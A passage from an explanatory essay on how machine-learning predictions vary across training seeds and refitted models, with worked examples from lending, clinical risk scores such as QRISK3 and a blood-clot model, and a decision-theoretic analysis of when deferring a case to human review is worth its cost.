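For a lender, disagreement depends on how far a person's mean credence is from the threshold and how widely the credences spread around that mean. If the spread follows a bell curve, the share of runs on the less common side of the threshold is

Φ(−|m − t| / s)

where m is the mean credence, t is the threshold, s is the standard deviation across seeds, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. For three of the lender's applicants, this gives:

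| Applicant | Distance from threshold | Standard deviation across seeds | Runs that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.003 | about 0.04% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.043 | about 41% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.040 | about 0.6% |

If the standard deviation were the same for everyone, ranking people by closeness to the threshold would give the same order as ranking them by disagreement. Miller and Blume's simulated task came fairly close to this, because the spread was only a little wider near the threshold than far below it. On such a task, the average credence would identify most of the seed-arbitrary decisions, although spreads may differ more between individuals than between levels of risk.

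Cross-seed disagreement and low confidence differ as signals when the model's credences are much less stable across seeds for some people than for others, as with A and B. A rule based on closeness to the threshold sends both A and B to a loan officer, even though training with another seed would almost never change the decision about A.

Abstaining on a single model's low confidence can also depend arbitrarily on the seed, because the lender would have one draw from B's range of credences instead of the mean. If the lender abstains on credences between 0.15 and 0.25, it would abstain on B with about 74% of seeds. With most of the remaining seeds, B's credence would be below 0.15, and B would get the loan without anyone knowing that the decision was unstable.

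Measuring B's spread requires runs that differ from early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes during an initial chaotic phase reliably make training runs diverge, and that this effect diminishes rapidly as training continues. A lender that saved money by training one network most of the way and then finishing 20 copies with different seeds would probably find too little disagreement.

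More runs won't help with mistakes that every run makes confidently, as may happen on chest X-rays. If the average credences are calibrated, approving B is no riskier than approving A despite B's wide spread, because applicants like B default as often as applicants like A.

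## Heart-risk scores: reporting an interval that crosses the treatment threshold

A doctor can seldom abstain, because the patient still has to choose whether to start treatment. Reporting an interval shows them both how different the model's answer might have been. Doctors and patients often face this choice with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. UK general practitioners use a score called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, give the example of a doctor who considers prescribing a statin when the estimated risk is at least 10%.

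A patient with a score of 13% is above the treatment threshold. If the interval around the score runs from 5% to 30%, an equally reasonable model could have put the same patient below the threshold.

### How often a refitted model changes the decision

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, propose a measure of this for each patient, which they call the classification instability index. A developer calculates it as follows:

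1. Build a model from the N patients in the dataset and record each patient's estimated risk.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of N patients, with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on that sample, including any tuning or selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
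6. For each patient, find the share of new models whose estimate is on the other side of the threshold from the original model's.

Unlike self-consistency, the index compares the refitted models with the original model, which the doctor will use. Suppose 18% of refitted models put a patient below 10%. If the original model puts the patient above 10%, the index is 0.18, although two refitted models picked at random would disagree 30% of the time. If the original model puts the patient below 10%, the index is 0.82, a warning to the doctor that most refitted models would reverse the decision.

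Riley, Pate and colleagues calculated the index for two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They used the same 10% threshold as for ten-year risk, although the outcome is different. One model used data on 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other used a random 500 of those patients, of whom 35 died. Both were lasso logistic regressions, which shrink the effects of weak predictors, sometimes to zero.

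| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted risks for a patient with an original risk of 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |
| Classification instability index | small, except very close to 0.10 | about 15% to 20% for some patients with an original risk of 0.20 |
| Average gap between refitted and original risks | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest average gap for any one patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

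The usual measure of performance, the c-statistic, does not reveal this variation. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. It was 0.80 for the model fitted to all the patients and 0.82 for the model fitted to 500. Among the refitted versions of the 500-patient model, 95% had a c-statistic between 0.77 and 0.82, even though their risk estimates for some patients varied greatly.

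A standard formula for the minimum sample size doesn't prevent the problem either, because it is designed to give an accurate average risk and limit overfitting. For a model with seven predictors of death after a heart attack, Riley and Collins calculated a minimum of 752 patients. With that many patients, refitted models gave risks from about 0.2 to 0.6 for patients whose original estimated risk was 0.4.

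The developer's other choices also affect how much the risks change when a model is refitted. On the same 752 patients, a random forest with the software's default settings had an average gap of 0.047 between refitted and original risks. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the gap to 0.019, the same as for the lasso. Holding back 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest then raised the gap to 0.045, mostly because the forest was trained on fewer patients.

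For logistic regression, a developer can estimate the instability before collecting the data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, separate the effect of sample size from the effect of a patient's characteristics. If x is the row of a patient's predictor values, n is the number of patients in the training data, and I is the average information that one patient provides about the model's coefficients, then

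variance of the patient's estimated log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Halving the width of an interval on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)) for a risk p, takes four times as many patients. People with unusual combinations of characteristics have wider intervals at any sample size. For a planned model of acute kidney injury with 795 patients, the expected 95% interval averaged 0.13 wide for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. The average probability of misclassification was 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients. With the same mix of patients, the developer would need roughly seven times as many patients to narrow the average interval for Asian patients to 0.13.

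### Adding seed variation to sampling variation

All these calculations vary the training sample, not the seed. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists noise in the data and randomness in training as separate sources of disagreement. Their variances add up:

total variance = variance across samples of the average over seeds + average variance across seeds within a sample

For example, if one patient's estimated risk has a standard deviation of 0.04 from the sample and 0.03 from the seed, the total is 0.05. Averaging over many seeds would remove the 0.03, but the 0.04 would remain unless the developer collected data from more patients.

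Ordinary logistic regression with a deterministic solver has no seed variation. Riley and Collins's lasso models have some, because cross-validation, which splits the patients into random groups, sets the amount of shrinkage. Random forests also vary with the seed. The published instability figures for these models may therefore include some seed variation, but they don't show how much.

A hospital that uses a neural network can capture the variation from both the patient sample and the seed by training each network on a new bootstrap sample with a new seed. Training 20 networks on the same patients would capture only the variation from the seed, which was much the smaller of the two in Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 records.

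### Five models for a suspected blood clot

The type of model can also change a patient's estimated risk. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five types on 6,087 patients with leg symptoms that suggested deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Ultrasound confirmed a clot in 1,146 of them, or 19%. Every model used the same six predictors, including age, active cancer and the result of a D-dimer blood test. In the table, AUC is another name for the c-statistic, and the last column gives one patient's estimated risk.

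| Model | AUC | Calibration | Risk for patient 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.84 | good | 0.011 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.84 | slightly too low at high risks | 0.028 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | good | 0.012 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | poor, with some risks too high | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | poor, with some risks too low | 0.10 |

The decision threshold was 2%, because a missed clot can be fatal. Two of the models put patient 195 above it and three put the patient below. For another patient, the neural network estimated a risk of 37%, ordinary logistic regression 36% and the random forest only 3%. These differences are much larger, but they wouldn't change the decision, since all the estimates are above 2%.

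Not all of this disagreement is arbitrary. The ridge regression and the support vector machine gave every patient in the dataset a risk above 2%, so a hospital would have good reason to reject them for this decision. Ordinary logistic regression and the neural network make a fairer comparison, since Yusufujiang and colleagues describe both as well calibrated. They report that the regression identified 98% of the patients with clots and ruled out a clot in 31% of those without one, compared with 82% and 75% for the network.

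But the network's figures don't fit good calibration at a 2% threshold. About 5% of the patients it ruled out had a clot, when fewer than 2% should have if its low risk estimates were accurate. Either those estimates were too low, or the published figures reflect a different threshold. The gap between the two models is therefore poor evidence of how often equally good models would make different decisions.

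The study also can't show how much the seed matters, because Yusufujiang and colleagues fitted one model of each type and report no repeated runs with new seeds. Neural networks and random forests both involve random choices, so another seed might have changed patient 195's predicted risk under either model. The researchers also measured performance on the same patients they used to build the models.

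They cite an earlier study with similar results for heart risk. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5% to 10.5%, a random forest gave 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network gave 2.4% to 7.2%. Switching from QRISK3 to either model could therefore move a patient from just above the 10% statin threshold to well below it.

### The case for giving each patient an interval

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) argues that every clinical model should provide the uncertainty of its risk estimates. In one example, a tool called CRASH gives a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months. The 95% interval is 0.477 to 0.693, so the risk is high throughout. By contrast, the heart-attack model with 500 patients gave one person a risk of 0.24 with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.58.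 A doctor who saw only the 0.24 wouldn't know that the interval ran from a fairly low risk to a very high one.

They argue mainly that a single figure doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the sample. An interval also helps a doctor decide whether to seek more information. If 60% of a patient's refitted risks are below the threshold and 40% above it, another test may be worthwhile. Regulators and guideline writers can use the intervals to judge whether a model is ready for use. Wide intervals for a minority group can show that the training data included too few of its members. Finally, an interval gives the doctor an answer when a patient asks how reliable the estimate is.

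Riley and colleagues also consulted patient groups. One representative of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival. The representative thought an interval might have led to different treatment and would certainly have left the family better informed. Others in the groups also generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were.

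Calculating the interval can also change the single estimate. In another example from the article, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, but the average of his bootstrap distribution is 0.047, so the recommendation changes to no biopsy. The average is the better guide because it accounts for uncertainty in the equation's coefficients. Whether the interval's width should also affect the decision depends on the consequences of waiting and of mistakes.

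### Why 0.05 to 0.30 can matter more than 0.30 to 0.95

For the statin decision, the position of the interval matters more than its width. An interval of 0.05 to 0.30 includes the threshold of 0.10, while one of 0.30 to 0.95 is more than twice as wide but lies entirely above it. If a patient's refitted risks follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the two intervals imply the following:

| 95% interval | Middle of the distribution | Refitted models below 0.10 |
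|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.13 | about 29% |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.74 | about 0.04% |

Riley and colleagues make the same point about intervals from 0.3 to 1 when the threshold is between 0.05 and 0.1. They add that an unstable score can still benefit the population. For example, prescribing statins to everyone with an estimated risk above 10% may reduce heart disease across the UK, even if a score developed on a different sample would have selected somewhat different people.

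The wide interval could still matter for another decision. A patient considering surgery with serious risks may need to know whether the chance of a heart attack is 0.30 or 0.95. Thresholds also vary from person to person. The *BMJ* article describes a prostate cancer risk of 0.005 with an interval of 0.001 to 0.10. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might consider even the upper end low enough to avoid a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests. A system can flag the intervals that matter only if its inputs include the decision the patient faces and the risk the patient would accept.

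Like a range of credences across seeds, an interval from refitted models can miss the true risk. Riley and Collins call it a stability interval instead of a confidence interval, because it describes how much the estimates vary and no fitted model is exactly true. Refitting the model on the original data cannot show whether the estimates are accurate, so a developer has to compare them with what happened to new patients. In one such comparison for a breast cancer recurrence model, described in the *BMJ* article, patients with an estimated risk of 0.2 had an actual risk of about 0.25 to 0.45.

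### How patients and doctors respond to intervals

A single risk is already hard to explain. If a doctor tells a patient that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years, the patient still does not know whether they will be one of the 30. Adding that the number could be anywhere from 15 to 50 introduces a second kind of uncertainty, which some statisticians consider an unnecessary complication. Others worry that it will make patients anxious or reduce their trust in the doctor. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for similar reasons.

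Riley and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that models always provide the uncertainty, but not that doctors always show it to patients. The Ewing sarcoma representative likewise thought some families wouldn't want an interval, especially if only one treatment was available.

The evidence on how people use these intervals is thin. The support from patient groups comes from conversations about what some patients say they want, which can't show whether intervals help them choose well. In a 2007 review cited by the *BMJ* article, Politi and colleagues concluded that patients' and doctors' responses to uncertainty may depend on their personalities and values and on how the uncertainty is presented. Fanconi and colleagues used intervals to flag cases among cancer patients starting chemotherapy, and suggested gathering more information whenever the interval for a patient's risk of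 needing acute care included the threshold of 0.2. A hospital could select patients for a closer look this way, but the study doesn't show whether doctors would then make better decisions.

### An interval for a risk and an interval for an outcome

The intervals above are for a patient's risk. An interval for the outcome itself is of little use when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. If a patient's risk of heart disease is 0.13, predicting that the patient will stay healthy is right only 87% of the time, so a prediction with a 95% guarantee would have to include both outcomes. Outcome intervals are more useful for quantities such as blood pressure.

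Suppose 20 networks that differ only in seed predict a patient's blood pressure next year. Their average is 140, with a standard deviation of 2. Patients with identical records also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of 12. These calculations assume bell curves:

| | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Predictions across seeds | 136 to 144 |
| Next year's blood pressure, ignoring the seeds | 116.5 to 163.5 |
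| Next year's blood pressure, including the seeds | 116.2 to 163.8 |

Accounting for disagreement between seeds widens the outcome interval by only about 0.3 at each end. But if the doctor treats anyone with a predicted pressure above 141, about 31% of seeds would lead to treatment. As with applicant B's loan, disagreement can matter a great deal for the decision even when it adds very little uncertainty about the outcome.

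Conformal prediction, a popular method for outcome intervals, sets the width from a model's errors on held-back cases. For a 90% interval, it finds the error size that about 90% of those cases don't exceed, then adds that amount to each new prediction and subtracts it to get the two ends of the interval. The errors already include any that the model's seed caused, so on average across patients, the interval doesn't need extra width for disagreement between seeds.

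Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?*, studied when disagreement does become important. They consider all the models in the Rashomon set, whose error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest, and build an interval that allows for the full range of their predictions. For ridge regression with normally distributed predictors, they prove that the result depends on a critical tolerance of order

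ε* = σ²/p

where σ² is the variance of the outcome that the predictors can't explain and p is the number of predictors. Below this tolerance, the intervals are about as wide as ordinary conformal ones. Above it, the disagreement between models determines most of the width.

A rough calculation gives the formula. Suppose the predictors are independent with variance 1. If a model's coefficients differ from the best ones by a vector d, its mean squared error rises by |d|², so every model in the set has |d|² ≤ ε. A typical patient's vector of predictor values has length about √p. A model's prediction for that patient can differ from the best model's by as much as √(εp), which equals the noise σ when ε = σ²/p.

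The critical tolerance is about 1/p of the unavoidable error σ², where p is the number of predictors. With eight predictors, models could be roughly 12% worse than the best before their disagreement mattered much, but only about 1% worse with 100 predictors. These percentages are rough because the theorem does not specify a constant factor. On six public datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found that the usual tolerances were all below the critical level, so multiplicity made no visible difference to the intervals.

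The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and ridge regression with a deterministic solver gives the same predictions for every seed. The theorem also concerns the most extreme predictions in the Rashomon set, which a limited number of seeds probably wouldn't reach. The result makes it less likely that seeds would noticeably widen outcome intervals for typical tabular data, but this still needs testing for each kind of model.

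### An 80% interval that held 20% of outcomes

Some developers make the opposite mistake and calculate the outcome interval from disagreement alone. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained five networks to predict songs' release years by minimizing squared error, then used the variance of the five predictions to calculate an 80% interval for each song. Only 20% of the true years fell inside these intervals.

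If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval must extend 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the prediction to include 80% of outcomes, but only 0.25 to include 20%. The networks' disagreement was therefore about a fifth as large as their typical error and accounted for only about 4% of the variance. With a typical error of 8.9 years, the intervals would have extended about 2.3 years on either side of the prediction instead of the necessary 11.4 or so.

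The networks shared the same training songs and could all be wrong about the same one, so adding more of them wouldn't have fixed the intervals. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead trained each network to predict both an average and a variance for the outcome. They then combined them:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted averages

The first term is the spread of outcomes that the networks predict among similar songs, and the second is the disagreement between networks. Intervals based on this total contained close to the intended share of songs.

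Disagreement is more useful when a case is unlike the training data. In the same paper, networks trained on handwritten digits became less certain about pictures of letters as the ensemble grew. An outcome interval that ignores disagreement can be too narrow for such cases, even if it contains the right share of outcomes overall. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with standard conformal intervals, which can look overconfident where a model is extrapolating. If a blood-pressure model learned mostly from middle-aged patients, and its runs disagree more about a 95-year-old than about other patients, it should therefore give the 95-year-old a wider interval.

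## A treatment decision worked through: when deferral is worth its cost

A hospital uses a model to decide which patients to treat for a disease. Treating a healthy person carries a loss of 1, from side effects and expense, and leaving a sick person untreated carries a loss of 9. Correct decisions carry no loss. If a patient has probability p of being sick, the expected loss is 1 − p with treatment and 9p without it. These are equal when p is 0.10, so 0.10 is the decision threshold.

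The hospital has trained the model many times with different seeds. For patient A, half the runs give a credence of 0.11 and half give 0.13. For patient B, half give 0.04 and half give 0.20. The average credence is 0.12 for both patients, but only B's cross-seed spread includes the threshold.

| Credence | Expected loss with treatment | Expected loss without treatment | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
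| Patient A, 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.99 | treat |
| Patient A, 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.17 | treat |
| Patient B, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.36 | do not treat |
| Patient B, 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 | treat |
| Average for either patient, 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.08 | treat |

### Why the spread alone changes nothing

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the hospital should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If it doesn't know which of B's credences is right, it should weight each by its chance of being right. The expected loss is then 0.88 for treating B, halfway between 0.96 and 0.80, and 1.08 for not treating B, halfway between 0.36 and 1.80. Patient A's figures are the same, so the hospital should treat both patients.

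This would happen with any numbers, because expected loss is a straight-line function of the credence. Averaging the losses gives the same result as averaging the credences first, so two patients with the same average credence have the same expected losses, however widely the runs disagree about one of them. The most serious objection to deferring because of disagreement is that once the hospital knows the average, the spread doesn't affect the choice between treating and not treating.

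The objection holds for that choice. But the hospital may also be able to ask a specialist, order a test or take a fuller history before deciding, and the value of doing so can depend on the spread.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a review reveals which of a patient's two credences is right. The hospital should treat patient A at either 0.11 or 0.13, so the review changes nothing and the expected loss stays at 0.88. Without a review, the hospital would also treat patient B. It would still do so at 0.20, with an expected loss of 0.80, but at 0.04 it would withhold treatment, which reduces the expected loss from 0.96 to 0.36. The average of 0.80 and 0.36 is 0.58, which is 0.30 less than B's expected loss of 0.88 without a review. Deferral is therefore worth up to 0.30 for B and nothing for A.

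For any patient whose average credence is above the threshold, the calculation is

value of the review = (1 + 9) × average shortfall below the threshold

where a credence above the threshold has a shortfall of zero. B's shortfall is 0.06 half the time, so the review is worth 10 × 0.03, or 0.30. For a patient whose average is below the threshold, the hospital would use the average excess above it instead.

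The formula depends on how often credences fall on the other side of the threshold and how far past it they fall, whereas voting rules depend only on how often. Suppose half the runs give patient C a credence of 0.099 and half give 0.141. C's vote is split as evenly as B's, so the binomial vote test and the self-consistency rule would abstain on both patients. But reviewing C saves only 0.005, a sixtieth of what reviewing B saves.

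Some very unstable decisions are therefore not worth reviewing. In a planned model of diabetic foot ulcers with a treatment threshold of 6%, Riley and colleagues found a high chance of misclassification for people with a true risk of 6.3%. If unnecessary treatment is assigned a loss of 1, a 6% threshold implies a loss of about 15.7 for a missed ulcer. Leaving one of these people untreated raises the expected loss by only 0.05.

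The review can't have negative value if it is free and the hospital uses the result sensibly. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents who have a single credence in each outcome and update it in the standard way. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof by comparing two averages. Without the evidence, an agent must choose one action and gets its average result, but with the evidence the agent can choose the best action for each finding, and the average of those results is at least as good. It is strictly better only if some finding would change the action, as one would for B but not for A.

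### When a reviewer has nothing to find

The figure of 0.30 depends on the reviewer being able to learn why the runs disagree. Suppose half the runs rely mainly on B's blood test and half on B's family history, and the hospital's record of that history may be wrong. A reviewer who phones the family might learn which runs had the better information. Patients like B would then divide into one group with a 4% risk and another with a 20% risk.

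The split may instead be optimization noise, meaning that training ended in different places for reasons unrelated to B. In that case, no fact about B would show that 0.04 or 0.20 is right. If the average is calibrated, about 12% of patients like B are sick, and knowing which seed produced which credence won't help identify them.

The remedy for noise is to average many runs. A hospital with only one model would leave B untreated half the time, so its expected loss would be 0.98, halfway between 0.88 and 1.08. Averaging many runs reduces this to 0.88 without a reviewer. A review that only looks into the disagreement then has no value, even though the individual runs still disagree as much as before.

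A hospital could use past patients to find out which situation it is in. It would collect cases with a split like B's, have reviewers say which credence seems right in each, and compare the actual disease rates of the two groups this creates. Rates near 4% and 20% would mean the reviewers had found a real difference, while rates near 12% in both groups would mean the reviews had added no information.

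A review can also provide information unrelated to why the runs differ. A perfect diagnostic test would show whether each patient was sick, so the hospital could avoid the whole expected loss of 0.88 for both A and B. The test is therefore worth the same for either one. Cross-seed spread helps to select patients only when the review can settle the disagreement between runs but not the diagnosis itself.

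Reviews are seldom perfect, and Good's original theorem covers only evidence learned with certainty. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to a method of updating on uncertain evidence, in which the agent discounts a finding according to its reliability. For B, a review is worth 0.14 if the reviewer picks the right credence 80% of the time. It is worth nothing if the reviewer is right less than 62.5% of the time, because the hospital should then treat B even when the reviewer favors 0.04.

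### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, the classical approach to abstention, assigns abstaining a fixed loss c. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the system should abstain when its expected loss from answering is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, for two labels, this means abstaining when the probability of the positive label is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when one label has a probability above 0.8.

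Unequal error costs move the two cut-offs, as *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes. In the treatment example, abstaining is best when c is less than both 1 − p and 9p, so the hospital should abstain when

c/9 < p < 1 − c

With c at 0.5, it would abstain on patients whose risk is between 0.056 and 0.50. Most of that range is above the threshold of 0.10, because treating people at fairly low risk means treating many who are healthy.

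This rule can't distinguish A from B when it is applied to the average credence. It abstains on both if c is below 0.88 and on neither if c is above that. A fixed c assumes that abstaining leads to the same loss for every patient. That is reasonable if someone else then makes the correct diagnosis for a set fee, but not if the review helps some patients more than others.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a more flexible version, in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case, so the hospital can include whatever loss remains after the review. If the review costs r and reveals which credence is right, abstaining costs r + 0.88 for A and r + 0.58 for B. Chow's rule now abstains on B whenever r is below 0.30 and never abstains on A. An expected-utility maximizer can therefore use disagreement to decide when to defer, as long as the disagreement changes the expected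 gain from a review.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which it calls impossible in practice. In this example, the credences vary by seed. With c at 0.5 and only one model, the hospital would defer B if the model came from the half of seeds that give 0.20. If it came from the half that give 0.04, the hospital would leave B untreated without a review, because 0.04 is below the lower cut-off of 0.056. The runs' disagreement about A doesn't change the decision, because 0.11 and 0.13 are both well inside the range for abstaining.

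A recent benchmark treats human review as an option with a price. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, used 15 datasets in which one outcome is rarer than the other, from credit default to equipment failure. Their system builds a set of plausible labels for each case and defers if the set contains both labels or neither. They calculate a break-even price for review:

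break-even price = reduction in the cost of errors per case / share of cases deferred

If half a hospital's patients resemble A and half resemble B, reviewing only those like B reduces the average loss by 0.15 and defers half the patients, so the break-even price per review is 0.30. Reviewing everyone reduces the average loss by the same amount but takes twice as many reviews, so the break-even price falls to 0.15. If a review's price is between 0.15 and 0.30, the program therefore pays for itself only when it leaves out patients like A.

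Singh and colleagues report that, under realistic review budgets, their rule led to lower expected costs than either always deciding or deferring when confidence was low. They used seeds only to repeat the experiments, so the benchmark doesn't test cross-seed disagreement as a trigger. Their break-even formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer could make mistakes, the break-even cost of review would be lower.

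### Rules for a set of credences

Averaging requires a weight for each credence, and some philosophers and statisticians think that evidence is often too thin to supply one. They represent a person's belief by a set of credences, sometimes called a credal set, and leave the set unaveraged. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for acting on such a set. These are their verdicts if the set contains each patient's two credences and everything between them:

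| Rule | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an action only if some other action is better on every credence | treat | either action |
| E-admissibility: accept any action that is best on at least one credence | treat | either action |
| Γ-maximin: choose the action with the smallest worst expected loss | treat | treat |
| Γ-maximax: choose the action with the smallest best expected loss | treat | do not treat |

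Under maximality, disagreement can affect which actions are permissible, contrary to the expected-utility objection. Every credence in A's set favors treatment, so the hospital has to treat A. B's set includes credences on both sides of the threshold, so the hospital may either treat B or leave B untreated. This alone isn't a reason to defer. If the hospital can't get a review, maximality doesn't help it choose between the two actions.

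Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. A review adds a third. Suppose it would reveal which of B's two credences is right and would cost 0.50. Under maximality the hospital may choose the review, because treating at once is worse than reviewing if 0.04 is right, and not treating is worse than reviewing if 0.20 is right. E-admissibility excludes the review because it isn't the best option under any weighting of the two credences. It is worth at most 0.375, when the weighted average credence equals the threshold. A hospital that used maximality could therefore accept a higher cost for a review than any expected-utility maximizer would.

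Γ-maximin gives the opposite result. The worst expected loss from treating B immediately is 0.96. If a review adds a loss of r, the expected loss from deferring is r + 0.36 if B's risk of disease is 0.04 and r + 0.80 if it is 0.20. The worst case is therefore r + 0.80, which is better than 0.96 only if r is below 0.16. An expected-utility maximizer would accept a review loss of up to 0.30, so when r is 0.20 it would defer, but a hospital using Γ-maximin would treat B immediately. Caution can lead to less deferral, as it does here, because the worst case for B is a high risk of disease, and immediate treatment already deals with most of that risk.

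A worst-case rule can even lead someone to pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele (2016) give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before learning which urn the coin selected, the bettor has a credence of 0.5 that the marble is black and an expected gain of 1.

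Learning which urn it is leaves this bettor worse off. That urn could hold from zero to ten black marbles, so the credence in black now spans 0 to 1. The worst expected result of betting is a loss of 1, so the bettor refuses. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn it is. A hospital could have the same problem if all its runs agreed on a patient's risk but disagreed about what a further test result would mean.

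Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they don't conclude that sets of credences are irrational. They prefer the more permissive rule of excluding only dominated actions. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows them to.

### Elga's argument for a single credence

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would not have a set of credences at all. Imagine someone whose credence in rain tomorrow covers the whole range from 10% to 80%. This person cares only about money and knows that two bets are coming, one immediately after the other:

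- **Against rain:** win $15 if it stays dry, and lose $10 if it rains.
- **On rain:** win $15 if it rains, and lose $10 if it stays dry.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single credence in rain accepts the bet against rain if that credence is below 60%, and the bet on rain if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. Under a rule such as maximality, the person with the range of credences may refuse each bet in turn. They could then end up with nothing instead of a certain $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

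One repair is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Another repair is to require later choices to fit earlier ones, so that someone who has refused the bet against rain must accept the bet on rain. But this person now has the same beliefs about rain, and the same money at stake, as someone who was only ever offered the bet on rain. Elga argues that the same choices must therefore be rational for both.

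Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend Γ-maximin against this argument. A person who uses that rule and thinks ahead will see that if they accept the bet against rain, they will also accept the bet on rain, for a guaranteed gain of $5. If they refuse the bet against rain, they will refuse the other bet too. They therefore accept both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule escapes the argument, but adds that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

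Other replies defend the permissive rules. According to Elga, Isaac Levi accepted the consequence and denied that a rational person must act on the same credence in every choice. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what makes a sequence of choices rational. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that we can avoid the problem by treating an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness.

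The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) replies more generally that a set of credences might accurately describe what someone believes even if every decision rule for such sets had a flaw. The kind of argument that rejects these sets because their decision rules are flawed would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

These replies make it reasonable to hold a set of credences, but they don't help much with patient B. The hospital has to act, and it will make similar decisions many times. Maximality would allow it to treat one patient like B and leave an identical patient untreated. To avoid this, the hospital needs another rule for breaking ties. An obvious choice is to use the average credence, which again means treating every patient like B unless a review is worthwhile.

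### Whether seeds are a set of reasonable credences

Elga's conclusion is compatible with disagreement between seeds. He allows that two people with the same evidence might rationally hold different credences, as long as each person's credence is a single number. One hospital could use a run that gives B 0.04 and another could use a run that gives B 0.20 without either violating his requirement, but a single decision maker who held both credences would violate it.

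Defenders of sets care most about which credences belong in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one interpretation of the set as a committee whose members together hold all the prior credences consistent with the evidence. Runs that differ only in seed look like such a committee. They learned from the same records by the same method, and their overall accuracy often gives no reason to prefer one to another.

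But the size of the disagreement between seeds depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Logistic regression with a deterministic solver would give the same prediction on every run, however little evidence there was. If each prediction were instead the average of a thousand neural networks trained with different seeds, the disagreement would almost disappear without any added evidence about the patient. A set of credences meant to show what the evidence leaves open shouldn't shrink for these reasons.

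Another problem is that the average may be better supported than any single run. Jordan's large ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks was more accurate than single networks. If the same is true of the hospital's model, the evidence favors 0.12 over both 0.04 and 0.20, and neither run's credence is a reasonable final opinion. A better set would contain only well-calibrated averages from different model designs and different samples of patients. If those still fell on both sides of 0.10, the hospital would have a much stronger case that the evidence doesn't settle B's treatment.

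The expected-utility argument also has a weakness here, because the share of runs that give 0.20 describes the training procedure and may not equal the probability that 0.20 is right. The hospital can partly check whether the two match. If 12% of patients like B turn out to be sick, and each has a true risk of either 4% or 20%, then half have the higher risk. If 8% turn out to be sick, only a quarter do, and the hospital should no longer treat such patients without a review.

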